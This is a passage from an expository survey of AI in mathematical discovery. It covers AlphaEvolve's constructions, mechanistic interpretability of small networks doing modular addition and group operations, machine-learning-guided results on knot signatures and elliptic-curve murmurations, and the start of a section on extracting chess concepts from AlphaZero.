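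Other objects are as hard to interpret as the programs. AlphaEvolve's best answer to one problem is a step function with 50,000 pieces, so irregular that it is difficult to plot. Another object is a set of 54,265 integers that raised a lower bound to 1.1584. Mathematicians soon raised that bound to about 1.1731 with methods closer to the earlier human constructions.

Asking for readable code can lower the score. For a problem about overlapping triangles with a small total area, search mode beat a known construction within hours. When the team asked for short, human-readable programs that work for any number of triangles, the results were worse than that construction for large numbers of triangles. The results improved after the team suggested the construction in the prompt as a starting point.

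By 2026, some newer systems did not present their results mainly as programs. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) mentions Aletheia, a DeepMind system that has produced several papers with little human involvement, so its readers have to follow an argument in prose. AlphaEvolve also remained in use, and its code can take a lot of work to understand. In one follow-up, five mathematicians wanted pairs of card orderings with a large d-invariant, which roughly measures the complexity of the network of orderings between the two. AlphaEvolve wrote about 50 lines of code, and at first the group couldn't tell what it was doing.

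Jordan Ellenberg, one of the five, noticed that the program shrinks to about five lines when the number of cards is a power of 2, such as 16. The five could analyse this shorter version, and they found that the networks were hypercubes, the higher-dimensional versions of a cube. The evaluator had rewarded only a large d-invariant. Ellenberg told Quanta Magazine that nobody had asked for hypercubes or expected to find them.

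## Reading the algorithm a small network learns for modular addition

Unlike a program written by FunSearch or AlphaEvolve, a neural network stores its method only as numerical weights. Researchers have worked out the method in detail for a few small networks. The best-known example adds two numbers modulo a prime p, which means it keeps the remainder after dividing their sum by p. For p = 7, 3 + 5 gives 1.

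Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) to do addition modulo p = 113. They trained their main network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, giving it the right answers but no method. It quickly memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*. By then the network must have had a general method, and Nanda and colleagues looked for it in the weights.

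### Adding numbers by adding angles

They found that the network arranges the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 1, the numbers go around the circle once in order. At frequency 2, each step is twice as long, so they go around twice. The method has four steps:

1. The network converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of its point on the circle, and does the same for b.
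2. It combines these coordinates into the point at angle w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is right and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It does this at several frequencies, adds up the scores for each c, and outputs the c with the highest total.

The network never has to subtract p, because a full turn leads back to the same point. For p = 7 and the sum 3 + 5, frequencies 1 and 2 give these scores:

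| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads by only 0.38, but with both frequencies it leads by 1.60. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a single circle gives high scores to the neighbours of the right answer. The problem is worse for larger primes. For p = 113, the neighbours score 0.998 at frequency 1, and the right answer scores 1. The network used five frequencies, and if they all had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

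Few people would add whole numbers this way, but every part of the method is standard mathematics. That made it much easier to recognise.

### Evidence from the weights and from deleting parts

Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, provided the first evidence. In the table that converts each number into the network's internal form, only six of the 56 possible frequencies for p = 113 had a noticeable size. The later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

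The network's 113³ scores (about 1.4 million, one for each choice of a, b and c) fit the formula well. A weighted sum of five cosines, with only the five weights to adjust, explains 95% of their variance. Single neurons show the same structure. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 each respond mostly to a single frequency.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network depends on these waves, which a good fit alone doesn't show. They used ablation, which means deleting part of a network's computation and measuring the effect. The intact network had a loss (a measure of error) of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss clearly worse. Deleting everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful. The middle layer affects the scores mainly through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency.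 When the researchers deleted those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives every answer the same probability.

The interpretation also explained why accuracy on unseen pairs improved suddenly during training. Nanda and colleagues tested earlier versions of the network with only the five frequencies and then without them. The circular method had formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. Accuracy rose afterwards, as weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have most completely demonstrated measures like these.

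### The clock and the pizza

Step 2 requires the network to multiply a's coordinates by b's. A transformer can do this with its attention mechanism, which controls how strongly each input counts. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) set the attention so that both inputs always counted equally, and trained the network on addition modulo 59. It learned a different method. They called the original method the clock and the new one the pizza.

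A pizza network takes the average of the two points. The midpoint between the points for a and b is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The line from the centre through this midpoint depends only on a + b, so the network can get the answer from it, much as one could tell which slice of a pizza a piece of topping is on. But the distance from the centre depends on a − b. The scores at one frequency are therefore:

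- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness when the two points are nearly opposite each other. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the sums are different. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. In the example with p = 7, both 4 + 4 and 3 + 5 give 1. The clock method gives this answer a score of 2 in both cases, while the pizza method gives it 2 for 4 + 4 but only 0.85 for 3 + 5.

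Researchers can therefore distinguish the two methods even when both networks always give the right answer. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score varies for reasons other than a − b. Their measure, distance irrelevance, runs from 0 to 1 and was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. They also found that networks switched sharply between the methods as attention strength and network width changed. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel, and others didn't use a circle.

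Comparing how well the clock and pizza formulas fit can be misleading. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which studies how the choice of learning rule affects the solution a network reaches, tested this on artificial scores and found that each formula explained 81% of the variance in pure scores generated by the other. Distance irrelevance was a clearer indicator. It ranged from 0.976 to 0.990 across the networks trained in that study, which puts them firmly on the clock side.

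In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained networks with fixed attention, which should learn the pizza method. In their main example, however, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the scores and the pizza formula only 86%. Most neurons carried a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave supports the right answer when the two points are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza method is weak. The network was using the pizza method with a correction that made its scores resemble those of the clock method.

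Yip and colleagues also explained the middle layer, which the earlier studies had treated as a black box. Each neuron there passes on its input if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. The neurons for one frequency differ in a starting angle φ, and these angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Leaving out the factor that depends on a − b, and writing s for w(a + b)/2, the sum of their outputs approximates the integral

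∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ from −π to π

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, as when estimating an integral by hand. In the main example, the estimate was within 3–5% of the exact value.

### Networks that combine shuffles

Researchers had a similar disagreement about networks trained on other groups (sets of operations that can be combined and undone), such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing them in order.

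*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, interpreted these networks through group representations. A representation assigns a matrix (a grid of numbers) to each shuffle, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for its inputs x and y, then scores each possible answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for xy followed by the inverse of z. The score is largest when z = xy. The clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. A rotation by angle θ has trace 2cos θ, so the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)).

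The formula explained 95–98% of the variance in the scores of four networks trained on addition modulo 113, but only 59% for one network trained on five-card shuffles.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Stander and colleagues, interpreted the same kind of network using cosets. The 24 shuffles that send card 1 to position 3 form a coset, and every other choice of card and position gives a similar set. Each neuron is associated with one such set, and its input is about zero when the combined shuffle belongs to that set. When the neuron is active, it raises the scores of all the shuffles outside the set. Every active neuron therefore raises the right answer's score, but no wrong answer's score is raised by all of them.

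Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both accounts correctly describe single neurons but neither explains how the neurons work together. They found that the matrices move a small set of points. With four cards, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron, one for each card, and every shuffle rotates or reflects the tetrahedron so that corners land on corners. With five cards, the points are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The movements of the points give the matrices of the first account. All shuffles that send card 1 to position 3 move the same point to the same place, which gives the cosets of the second account. A complete circuit needs at least one neuron for every pair of points, or 25 neurons for five points.

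This explained why networks learn one representation of the five-card shuffles much more often than another, even though both use 4 × 4 matrices. The difference had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest suitable set has five points for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so the rare one needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) have since used cosets to interpret addition too. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5.

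A prime modulus has no factors other than 1 and itself, but a neuron can still use a wave to compute an approximate remainder. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so the response of a neuron with this wave depends only on the remainder after division by 6. Modulo 67, a wave of the same frequency repeats every 6.09 numbers, so numbers that are 6 apart get nearly the same response. McCracken and colleagues call a group of numbers with nearly the same response an approximate coset. They found approximate cosets in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks, and the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts for most of these networks.

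Their account covers more networks than either the clock or the pizza algorithm, but it is less specific. Someone who knew only that a network combines approximate remainders could not predict that it would be less confident about 3 + 5 than about 4 + 4.

### Compact proofs

Ablations and other edits did not settle the dispute over shuffles. Stander and colleagues edited their networks to test the coset account, and the results were consistent with it. But Wu and colleagues got similar results when they made the same edits to a network for which the coset account could not be true.

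In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a harder test. If a network has a limited number of possible inputs, anyone can prove how accurate it is by running it on all of them, without understanding how it works. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove a similar result with less calculation, just as someone who knows that a multiplication table is symmetric needs to check only half of it. A good interpretation should therefore yield a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the true one.

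The networks take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, so there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. The interpretation is that a network attends more to larger numbers and copies the one it attends to most. The table gives averages over 151 networks for three of the 102 proof strategies tried.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
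| Cubic | The order of the numbers hardly matters, and inputs with at most three different numbers settle the rest | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Attention also rises steadily with the size of the number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about 4 million times less calculation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof is shorter still, but it guarantees less because it relies on simplifications that don't match the networks exactly.

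Wu and colleagues used the same test on 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles. Their program builds an ideal network that follows the interpretation exactly. For each input, it calculates the right answer's lead in the ideal network and how much of that lead the real network's differences could remove. If the lead is 5 and the possible loss is 3, the real network must be right on that input. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs where the lead is larger than the possible loss. A wrong interpretation can make this figure too low to be useful, but the guarantee still holds because the program compares the ideal network with the actual weights.

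Brute force needs 14,400 runs of a network, one for each pair of shuffles. The ideal network needs only one run because of its symmetry, but comparing it with the real network takes further work. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but gave no guarantee for about half of them. The coset account gave no guarantee for any of the networks.

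Wu and colleagues examined the networks without a guarantee and found that many lacked neurons for some pairs of points, or had neurons that didn't fit together as the interpretation required. All 100 networks had fitted the earlier descriptions of single neurons, so by that standard they all counted as understood. The average guarantee for the 55 networks without these faults was 91.7%.

Failing to find a compact proof is only weak evidence against an interpretation. People have to decide how to turn the interpretation into a calculation, and a poor choice can prevent a good interpretation from yielding a compact proof. Small unexplained errors also usually cancel out in practice, but a proof must allow for the worst case, in which they add up, unless someone can show otherwise. In the main example of Yip and colleagues, the actual error was 3–5%, but the quick proof only guaranteed that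 it was below 48–70%, depending on the frequency.

### From small networks to language models

Researchers have found similar methods in other small networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same use of waves in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time and has no attention mechanism.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) interprets the algorithm that networks learn for multiplication modulo a prime as a clock too, once each number is replaced by its discrete logarithm, which is its exponent when it is written as a power of a fixed base. For p = 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents, and 3⁵ is 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. An earlier study had found that networks used all frequencies with no clear pattern, but the pattern is simple when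 the numbers are in order of their exponents instead of their usual order. An internal representation can therefore look disorganised only because people are using the wrong labels.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three mid-sized language models do ordinary addition, where 3 and 13 are different answers. A circle that repeats every 10 numbers would give both the same position. They found that the models represent numbers on a generalised helix, shaped like a coiled spring, which combines circles with a component that increases with the number. They propose that the models add with a version of the clock algorithm, turning the helix positions for a and b into the position for a + b.

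This is good evidence that the circles are not peculiar to tiny networks. However, it covers only one basic skill of models that do many other things, and the researchers knew the right answers in advance. Nanda and colleagues had already needed a lot of manual work to interpret a single small network, and they thought larger ones would require automated methods.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to automate compact proofs. A crosscoder is a separate model that describes the activity in all of a network's layers with one shared list of features. In principle, a single procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about its network, but the errors are still too large to guarantee anything about a whole language model, even one with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The method can give a meaningful bound for one middle layer at a time.

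One difficulty is that several features usually affect a neuron at once. With a standard crosscoder, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 10% of a layer's performance. Training the crosscoder to avoid these overlaps raised the share preserved to about 60%.

### Editing the representations

In the small networks, people can predict how an edit will change the answers. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one of the circles from their pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. It failed completely at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts for pairs that are nearly opposite on that circle. The clock network's accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b. With three circles, the pizza network got 91.4% of the answers right, and the clock network got all of them right. These results support the interpretation better than a general drop in accuracy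 would, because the interpretation predicts which sums will go wrong.

Such predictions are less exact in language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark intervened on the helix and found that it has a strong causal role in addition and subtraction. It also matters for multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic, but they propose the clock method only for addition.

No published study appears to recover an algorithm in this detail from a Lean prover or from a model that does research-level mathematics. The closest work seems to be *Steering LLMs for Formal Theorem Proving* (2025), which edits a language model's internal activity while it writes formal proofs. It treats informal, natural-language reasoning as a direction in that activity and uses it to guide the proof steps. The edit can change which steps the model tries, but Lean's kernel still checks the resulting proof. The study calls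 it a central open question how informal reasoning affects formal proving inside a model, so this kind of steering doesn't require knowing the model's algorithm. Neither does attribution in knot theory or the use of concept vectors in the chess program AlphaZero, where researchers looked for one useful idea in a network and left most of its computation unexplained.

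## From a trained network to a theorem about knots and a pattern in elliptic curves

Mathematicians can get a theorem out of a trained network without working out its whole algorithm. If a network predicts one quantity from others much better than chance, on examples it hasn't seen, there is probably some relation between them. Mathematicians can then find out which inputs the prediction depends on, guess a formula and try to prove it. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) used this procedure on knots. A few months later, another group found a new pattern in elliptic curves while trying to explain why a much simpler program worked.

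### Two descriptions of a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled piece of string with its ends joined. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same however someone moves the string without cutting it.

One invariant, the signature, is a whole number. To calculate it, a mathematician takes a surface whose edge is the knot, draws loops on the surface and records in a symmetric table of numbers how they wind around each other. The signature is the number of positive eigenvalues of this table minus the number of negative ones. Eigenvalues measure how much a table of numbers, used as a transformation, stretches space in certain directions. The signature limits how simple a surface in four-dimensional space can be if its edge is the knot. For example, if the knot has signature −8, the surface must have at least four holes.

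Other invariants describe the space around the knot. For most knots, this space has exactly one hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, so the space's volume is an invariant. The measurements of the widest possible tube around the knot are also invariants. Cutting open the tube's surface and laying it flat gives a parallelogram. One side, the longitude, runs along the knot and has length λ. The other, the meridian, goes once around the string. With the longitude horizontal, the meridian is an arrow with horizontal part a and vertical part b, which mathematicians combine into the complex number μ = a + bi.

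### Measuring which inputs matter

The mathematicians suspected that the geometric invariants were related to the algebraic ones, and they chose the signature as a test case. They trained a network with three layers of 300 units to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. The network was right for 78% of unseen knots, compared with a baseline of 25%. It was never off by more than 2, the smallest possible error, because the signature of a knot is always even.

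The next step was attribution, which estimates how much each input matters to a network's output. Davies and colleagues illustrate the idea with Euler's formula for solids. Suppose a network has learned to predict a solid's number of faces from its number of vertices V, number of edges E, volume and surface area, using the correct rule, E − V + 2. A small change in V or E changes the prediction, but a change in volume or surface area doesn't. Attribution would therefore identify V and E as the inputs that matter, but a person would still have to find the rule.

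For the knots, the measure of an input xᵢ was

rᵢ = the average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

where L is the network's loss. The derivative ∂L/∂xᵢ is how fast the loss changes when xᵢ changes slightly. The team put all the inputs on a comparable scale first, since otherwise the choice of units would affect the result.

The network was most sensitive to the inputs λ, a and b. High sensitivity alone is weak evidence, because a network can use either of two inputs that carry the same information. The team therefore trained a second network on only these three measurements. It predicted the signature about as well as the first, but the team still had no formula.

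### Natural slope, a false conjecture and a theorem

The mathematicians combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λa / (a² + b²)

Re means the real part of a complex number. Geometrically, if you start on the meridian and walk at right angles to it until you return to it, you have gone once along the longitude minus some number of meridians. That number is the slope. It is 0 if the parallelogram is a rectangle, and far from 0 if it is very slanted.

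The slope is usually close to twice the signature. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the knot 12a52, with λ = 27.7228 and μ = −1.2838 + 0.5145i. Its slope is about −18.6, and twice its signature is −16. For the simpler knot 6₁, the slope is about 1.8 and the signature is 0. A linear model that used only the slope also reached 78% accuracy. This doesn't show that the network calculated the slope internally, since two predictors can be equally accurate but wrong about different knots.

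Writing σ for the signature and vol for the volume, the first conjecture was that some constants c₁ and c₂ satisfy, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ − slope| < c₁ · vol + c₂

Several large datasets supported the conjecture, but it is false. The team built about 36,000 knots from braids of a special form, chosen to violate the conjecture, and found counterexamples among them. One way to get a counterexample is to twist three strands of a suitable knot together many times. After q full twists, the slope is roughly −9q and twice the signature is roughly −8q, so after 1,000 twists they differ by about 1,000, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. Such knots are far from typical, so a random sample can easily miss them.

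The inequality that the mathematicians proved is

|2σ − slope| ≤ c · vol / inj³

Here inj is the injectivity radius, the largest radius at which a ball centred anywhere outside the tube doesn't overlap itself. Halving it makes the bound eight times as large. In the twisted knots, the injectivity radius must shrink towards zero, because the difference keeps growing and the volume doesn't. In the data, c had to be at least 0.234, and the team conjectured that 0.3 is enough. They also proved a version that doesn't use the injectivity radius. It corrects the slope for certain short closed paths, and the remaining error is at most a constant times the volume.

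The proof explains the correlation. Davies and colleagues construct a surface that has the knot as its edge and winds around it n times, where n is the even number nearest the slope. An older formula then gives the signature as n/2 plus a term that depends on the surface. The surface can be simple enough that vol/inj³ limits this term.

People learned two things from the network, that the geometry predicts the signature and that three measurements are enough to predict it. They supplied the measurements, the definition of slope, both conjectures, the counterexamples and the proof themselves.

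### Two objections to the knot result

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Davis (2021) divided the knot project into eleven steps and found that only two used machine learning. He argued that conventional statistics would probably have been enough. There were only about twelve inputs, three of them relevant, and almost three million examples, so he saw no need for a network with 200,000 parameters.

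Davis is probably right about this case, although he did not run the simpler methods to check. He gets some support from Davies and colleagues, who write that their initial scatter plots compared several invariants, and that the strongest surprising correlation was between the signature and a, the horizontal part of the meridian. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they credit machine learning with revealing that relation. A straight-line fit to λ, a and b could have understated it, because the slope divides by a² + b², but standard statistical methods can handle curved relations too.

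The choice of inputs also limits how far natural slope is a machine-made concept. If the mathematicians had left out the tube's measurements, attribution could not have identified them as important. Humans defined both the slope and the quantities it is built from, and a machine helped select those quantities. DeepMind's announcement (2021) similarly credits the mathematician Marc Lackenby with discovering the slope, guided by attribution.

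A second result by Davies and colleagues is harder to attribute to simple statistics, as Davis accepts. It concerns Bruhat intervals, the networks of orderings in which AlphaEvolve later found hypercubes. Each interval has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial. According to a conjecture about 40 years old, the interval's unlabelled shape determines this polynomial. The shape can have 362,880 points, far too many for a person to take in.

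Each connection in an interval stands for a swap of two items. The network's input did not include which items were swapped, but the parts of the intervals that most affected its predictions contained unusually many swaps involving the first or last item. This unexpected pattern led the mathematicians to split each interval into a hypercube and a smaller interval, and they proved a formula that gives the polynomial from a particular split. If the formula works for every split of this kind, as they conjecture, the old conjecture is true. A computer check of about three million intervals found no exceptions. Here, too, people designed the network around known mathematics and chose which versions of the problem to try.

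Later papers also apply machine learning to knots. *Colored Jones Polynomials and the Volume Conjecture* (2025) uses 177,316 polynomials to predict the volumes of knots. An existing conjecture already gave reason to expect a relation between the two. *Computations of the slice genus and the unknotting number of links* (2026) uses machine learning to calculate invariants that are hard to compute. No later theorem about natural slope seems to have appeared. The 2021 paper left open a sharper conjecture for random knots, in which the difference grows only with the square root of the volume.

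### Classifying elliptic curves by rank

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of a certain kind of cubic equation, such as y² + y = x³ − x. If it has only finitely many solutions in fractions, its rank is 0. Otherwise its rank is a positive whole number that measures how large the set of these solutions is. Nobody knows a method that finds the rank of every curve.

Counting solutions modulo a prime p is much easier. The number a_p is p minus the number of solutions. For p = 2, all four pairs of 0s and 1s solve y² + y = x³ − x, a curve of rank 1, so a₂ = 2 − 4 = −2. The rank 0 curve y² + y = x³ + x² + x has only two solutions modulo 2, so a₂ = 0. Number theorists had long known that curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions modulo p, and therefore lower values of a_p.

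He, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Murmurations of elliptic curves*, described each curve by its values of a_p for the first 1,000 primes. They used logistic regression rather than a neural network, which means their classifier multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. It separated ranks 0 and 1 with a score of 0.961 and ranks 0 and 2 with 0.996. Experts had pointed out that a known sign, the root number, distinguishes rank 0 from rank 1. Ranks 0 and 2 have the same root number, so the classifier must have used something else to separate them.

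Logistic regression has one weight per input, so people can interpret it without attribution. A smaller version used only the ten primes up to 29 to separate ranks 0 and 1 from higher ranks, with about 95% accuracy. All ten weights are negative, so more solutions mean a higher predicted rank. For the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, the weights are also nearly proportional to (log p)/p, with ratios between 3.07 and 3.23 in absolute value. Number theorists use the same weighting in Mestre–Nagao sums, a classical way to estimate rank, so this classifier had largely recovered a concept that people already had.

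### The pattern in the averages

According to Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight* (2024), the new pattern emerged after Kyu-Hwan Lee asked an undergraduate, Alexey Pozdnyakov, to find out why the classifiers worked so well. Pozdnyakov took curves with conductors between 7,500 and 10,000. (The conductor is a whole number whose prime factors are the primes at which a curve behaves badly.) For each prime p, he averaged a_p over the 4,328 curves of rank 0 and separately over the 5,194 curves of rank 1, then plotted both averages.

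The averages formed two waves that roughly mirrored each other. Rank 0 had the higher average at first, the two met at about p = 1,151, and then rank 1 was higher until about p = 2,731. If higher rank simply meant more solutions, the rank 1 average would always be lower. The group called the waves *murmurations*, after the moving shapes of starling flocks.

This pattern can't be seen in a single curve. Near p = 400, a_p can range from −40 to 40, while a formula that He and colleagues fitted to curves with similar conductors gives an average between 1 and 2 for rank 0 curves. The averages also have to cover a narrow range of conductors, because the pattern depends on p divided by the conductor. Doubling the conductor stretches the wave to primes about twice as large, so averaging over all conductors up to 100,000 mixes waves of many lengths and makes the pattern much less visible.

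Luck helped in the discovery. The database Pozdnyakov used was already sorted by conductor, and he left a_p at its natural size, whereas experts usually rescale it. Thomas Oliver, another of the discoverers, told Quanta Magazine that they would not have found the waves without Pozdnyakov. *On Murmurations and Trace Formulas* (2025) cautions that people can overstate the importance of scale, because rescaled values show a similar pattern with smaller waves.

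The pattern also appeared in principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. For a narrow range of conductors, the weights of the main direction rose and fell with p, crossing zero at about the same primes as the averages. The machine therefore contributed a success that needed explaining and a list of oscillating weights. People chose a_p as the input, grouped the curves by conductor, took the averages and recognised that the result was new.

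In this case the discoverers largely accept that simple statistics were enough. In *Murmurations*, He, Lee and colleagues (2026) write that they used "relatively simple techniques" on data that experts had studied for years. Anyone with the database could have plotted the averages, but apparently nobody thought to until the classifiers gave them a reason.

More advanced methods might even have drawn attention away from the discovery. He and colleagues report that murmurations do appear in saliency curves, which show how sensitive a network is to each input, but that Mestre–Nagao sums dominate the signal. A summary by IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes a study in which neural networks picked up both patterns, and the balance between them shifted during training. Someone who looked at just the most influential inputs could have concluded that the network had learned only what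 number theorists already knew.

### Which murmurations have proofs

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, calculated data for more than a billion elliptic curves and found the same shape at larger and larger primes. He also found it in other L-functions, functions built from sequences of numbers such as a_p. Cowan (2023) proposed an explanation in *Murmurations and explicit formulas*. A classical formula expresses sums over primes as a sum of waves, one for each zero of an L-function. If the zeros in a family have a regular structure, some of the waves remain after averaging. Cowan also tested a family whose zeros have no clear structure and found no murmurations. He ignored an error term, so the explanation is not a proof.

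Zubrilina (2023) gave the first proof, in *Murmurations*. It gives an exact formula for the pattern in modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions with their own versions of a_p. Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, but the forms that come from elliptic curves are a tiny part of Zubrilina's family, so a formula for the average over the whole family doesn't determine the average over those forms.

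Other proofs followed for Dirichlet characters, which are simple repeating sequences, and for further families of modular forms. *Murmurations in the depth aspect* (Burrin, Kuperberg and colleagues, 2026) treated modular forms whose level, the counterpart of the conductor, is a growing power of one prime. *Murmurations in the Depth Aspect for Maass and Modular Forms* (2026) extended this work, and *Murmurations of quadratic Hecke L-functions of the Gaussian field* (2026) gave the formula for another family. The last two papers assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a much wider class of functions.

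Elliptic curves themselves are harder. Sawin and Sutherland (2025), in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height*, order them by height, which measures the size of the numbers in the equation, because mathematicians can prove much more about that order than about order by conductor. But curves of equal height can have very different conductors. For example, y² = x³ − 11x + 6 has conductor 17, and y² = x³ + 11x + 6 has conductor 100,736. A plain average at each prime would blur their waves together, so Sawin and Sutherland first average each curve over a range of primes that grows with its conductor.

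*Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (November 2026) also orders curves by height and notes that the waves are not visible without that first averaging step. According to *BSD Invariants and Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (2026), Sawin and Sutherland's statement about curves ordered by height is a conjecture. Sawin and Sutherland call the prospects of even a partial proof "grim" for curves ordered by conductor, as in Pozdnyakov's plot.

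## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

The mathematicians who studied knots and elliptic curves chose the quantities their programs worked with, so the resulting concepts were built from human ones. AlphaZero, which McAllester's MathZero is modelled on, had no human chess concepts to build on because it learned only from the rules and its own games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from its network and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

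A chess concept is advice about what to play rather than a definition or a theorem, and in most positions nobody can prove that the advice is right. The experiment is still relevant to mathematical AI because its method needs no human labels and people took the final test.

An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts can be calculated accurately from the network's internal numbers, even though AlphaZero was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues were looking for concepts beyond these human ones.

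### Finding a concept as a direction

Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers, z, called activations. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as another list of the same length, v. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the position shows the concept. Geometrically, v is a direction, and the score measures how far the position's activations lie along it.

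To find v without labels, they used AlphaZero's search, which explores a tree of moves and replies before each move. It ends up with a preferred line of play and many weaker ones. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it gains something, such as more active pieces, then positions on that line should show more of it than positions at the same depth on a weaker line. The optimisation problem is:

minimise ‖v‖₁

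subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every t ≤ T and j ≤ J

- v is the concept's direction in one chosen layer.
- ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Making it small tends to set most entries to zero, so that v contains little irrelevant information.
- z⁺(t) is the list of activations t moves into the preferred line.
- z⁻(t, j) is the list at the same depth on a weaker line that leaves the preferred one at step j.
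- T is the length of the lines. J is the latest departure point, usually T − 5, which leaves the weaker line enough moves to develop.

The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality when a plan aims to prevent something. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero's search rates about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary.

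As printed, the problem has a useless answer. If every entry of v is zero, both sides of every inequality are zero and ‖v‖₁ is as small as it can be. A working version has to require a gap between the two sides. Here is an invented example with three activations, two depths and a required gap of 1:

| Depth | Preferred line | Weaker line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 1) | (2, −1, 1) |
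| 2 | (4, 3, 1) | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 1, −1) |
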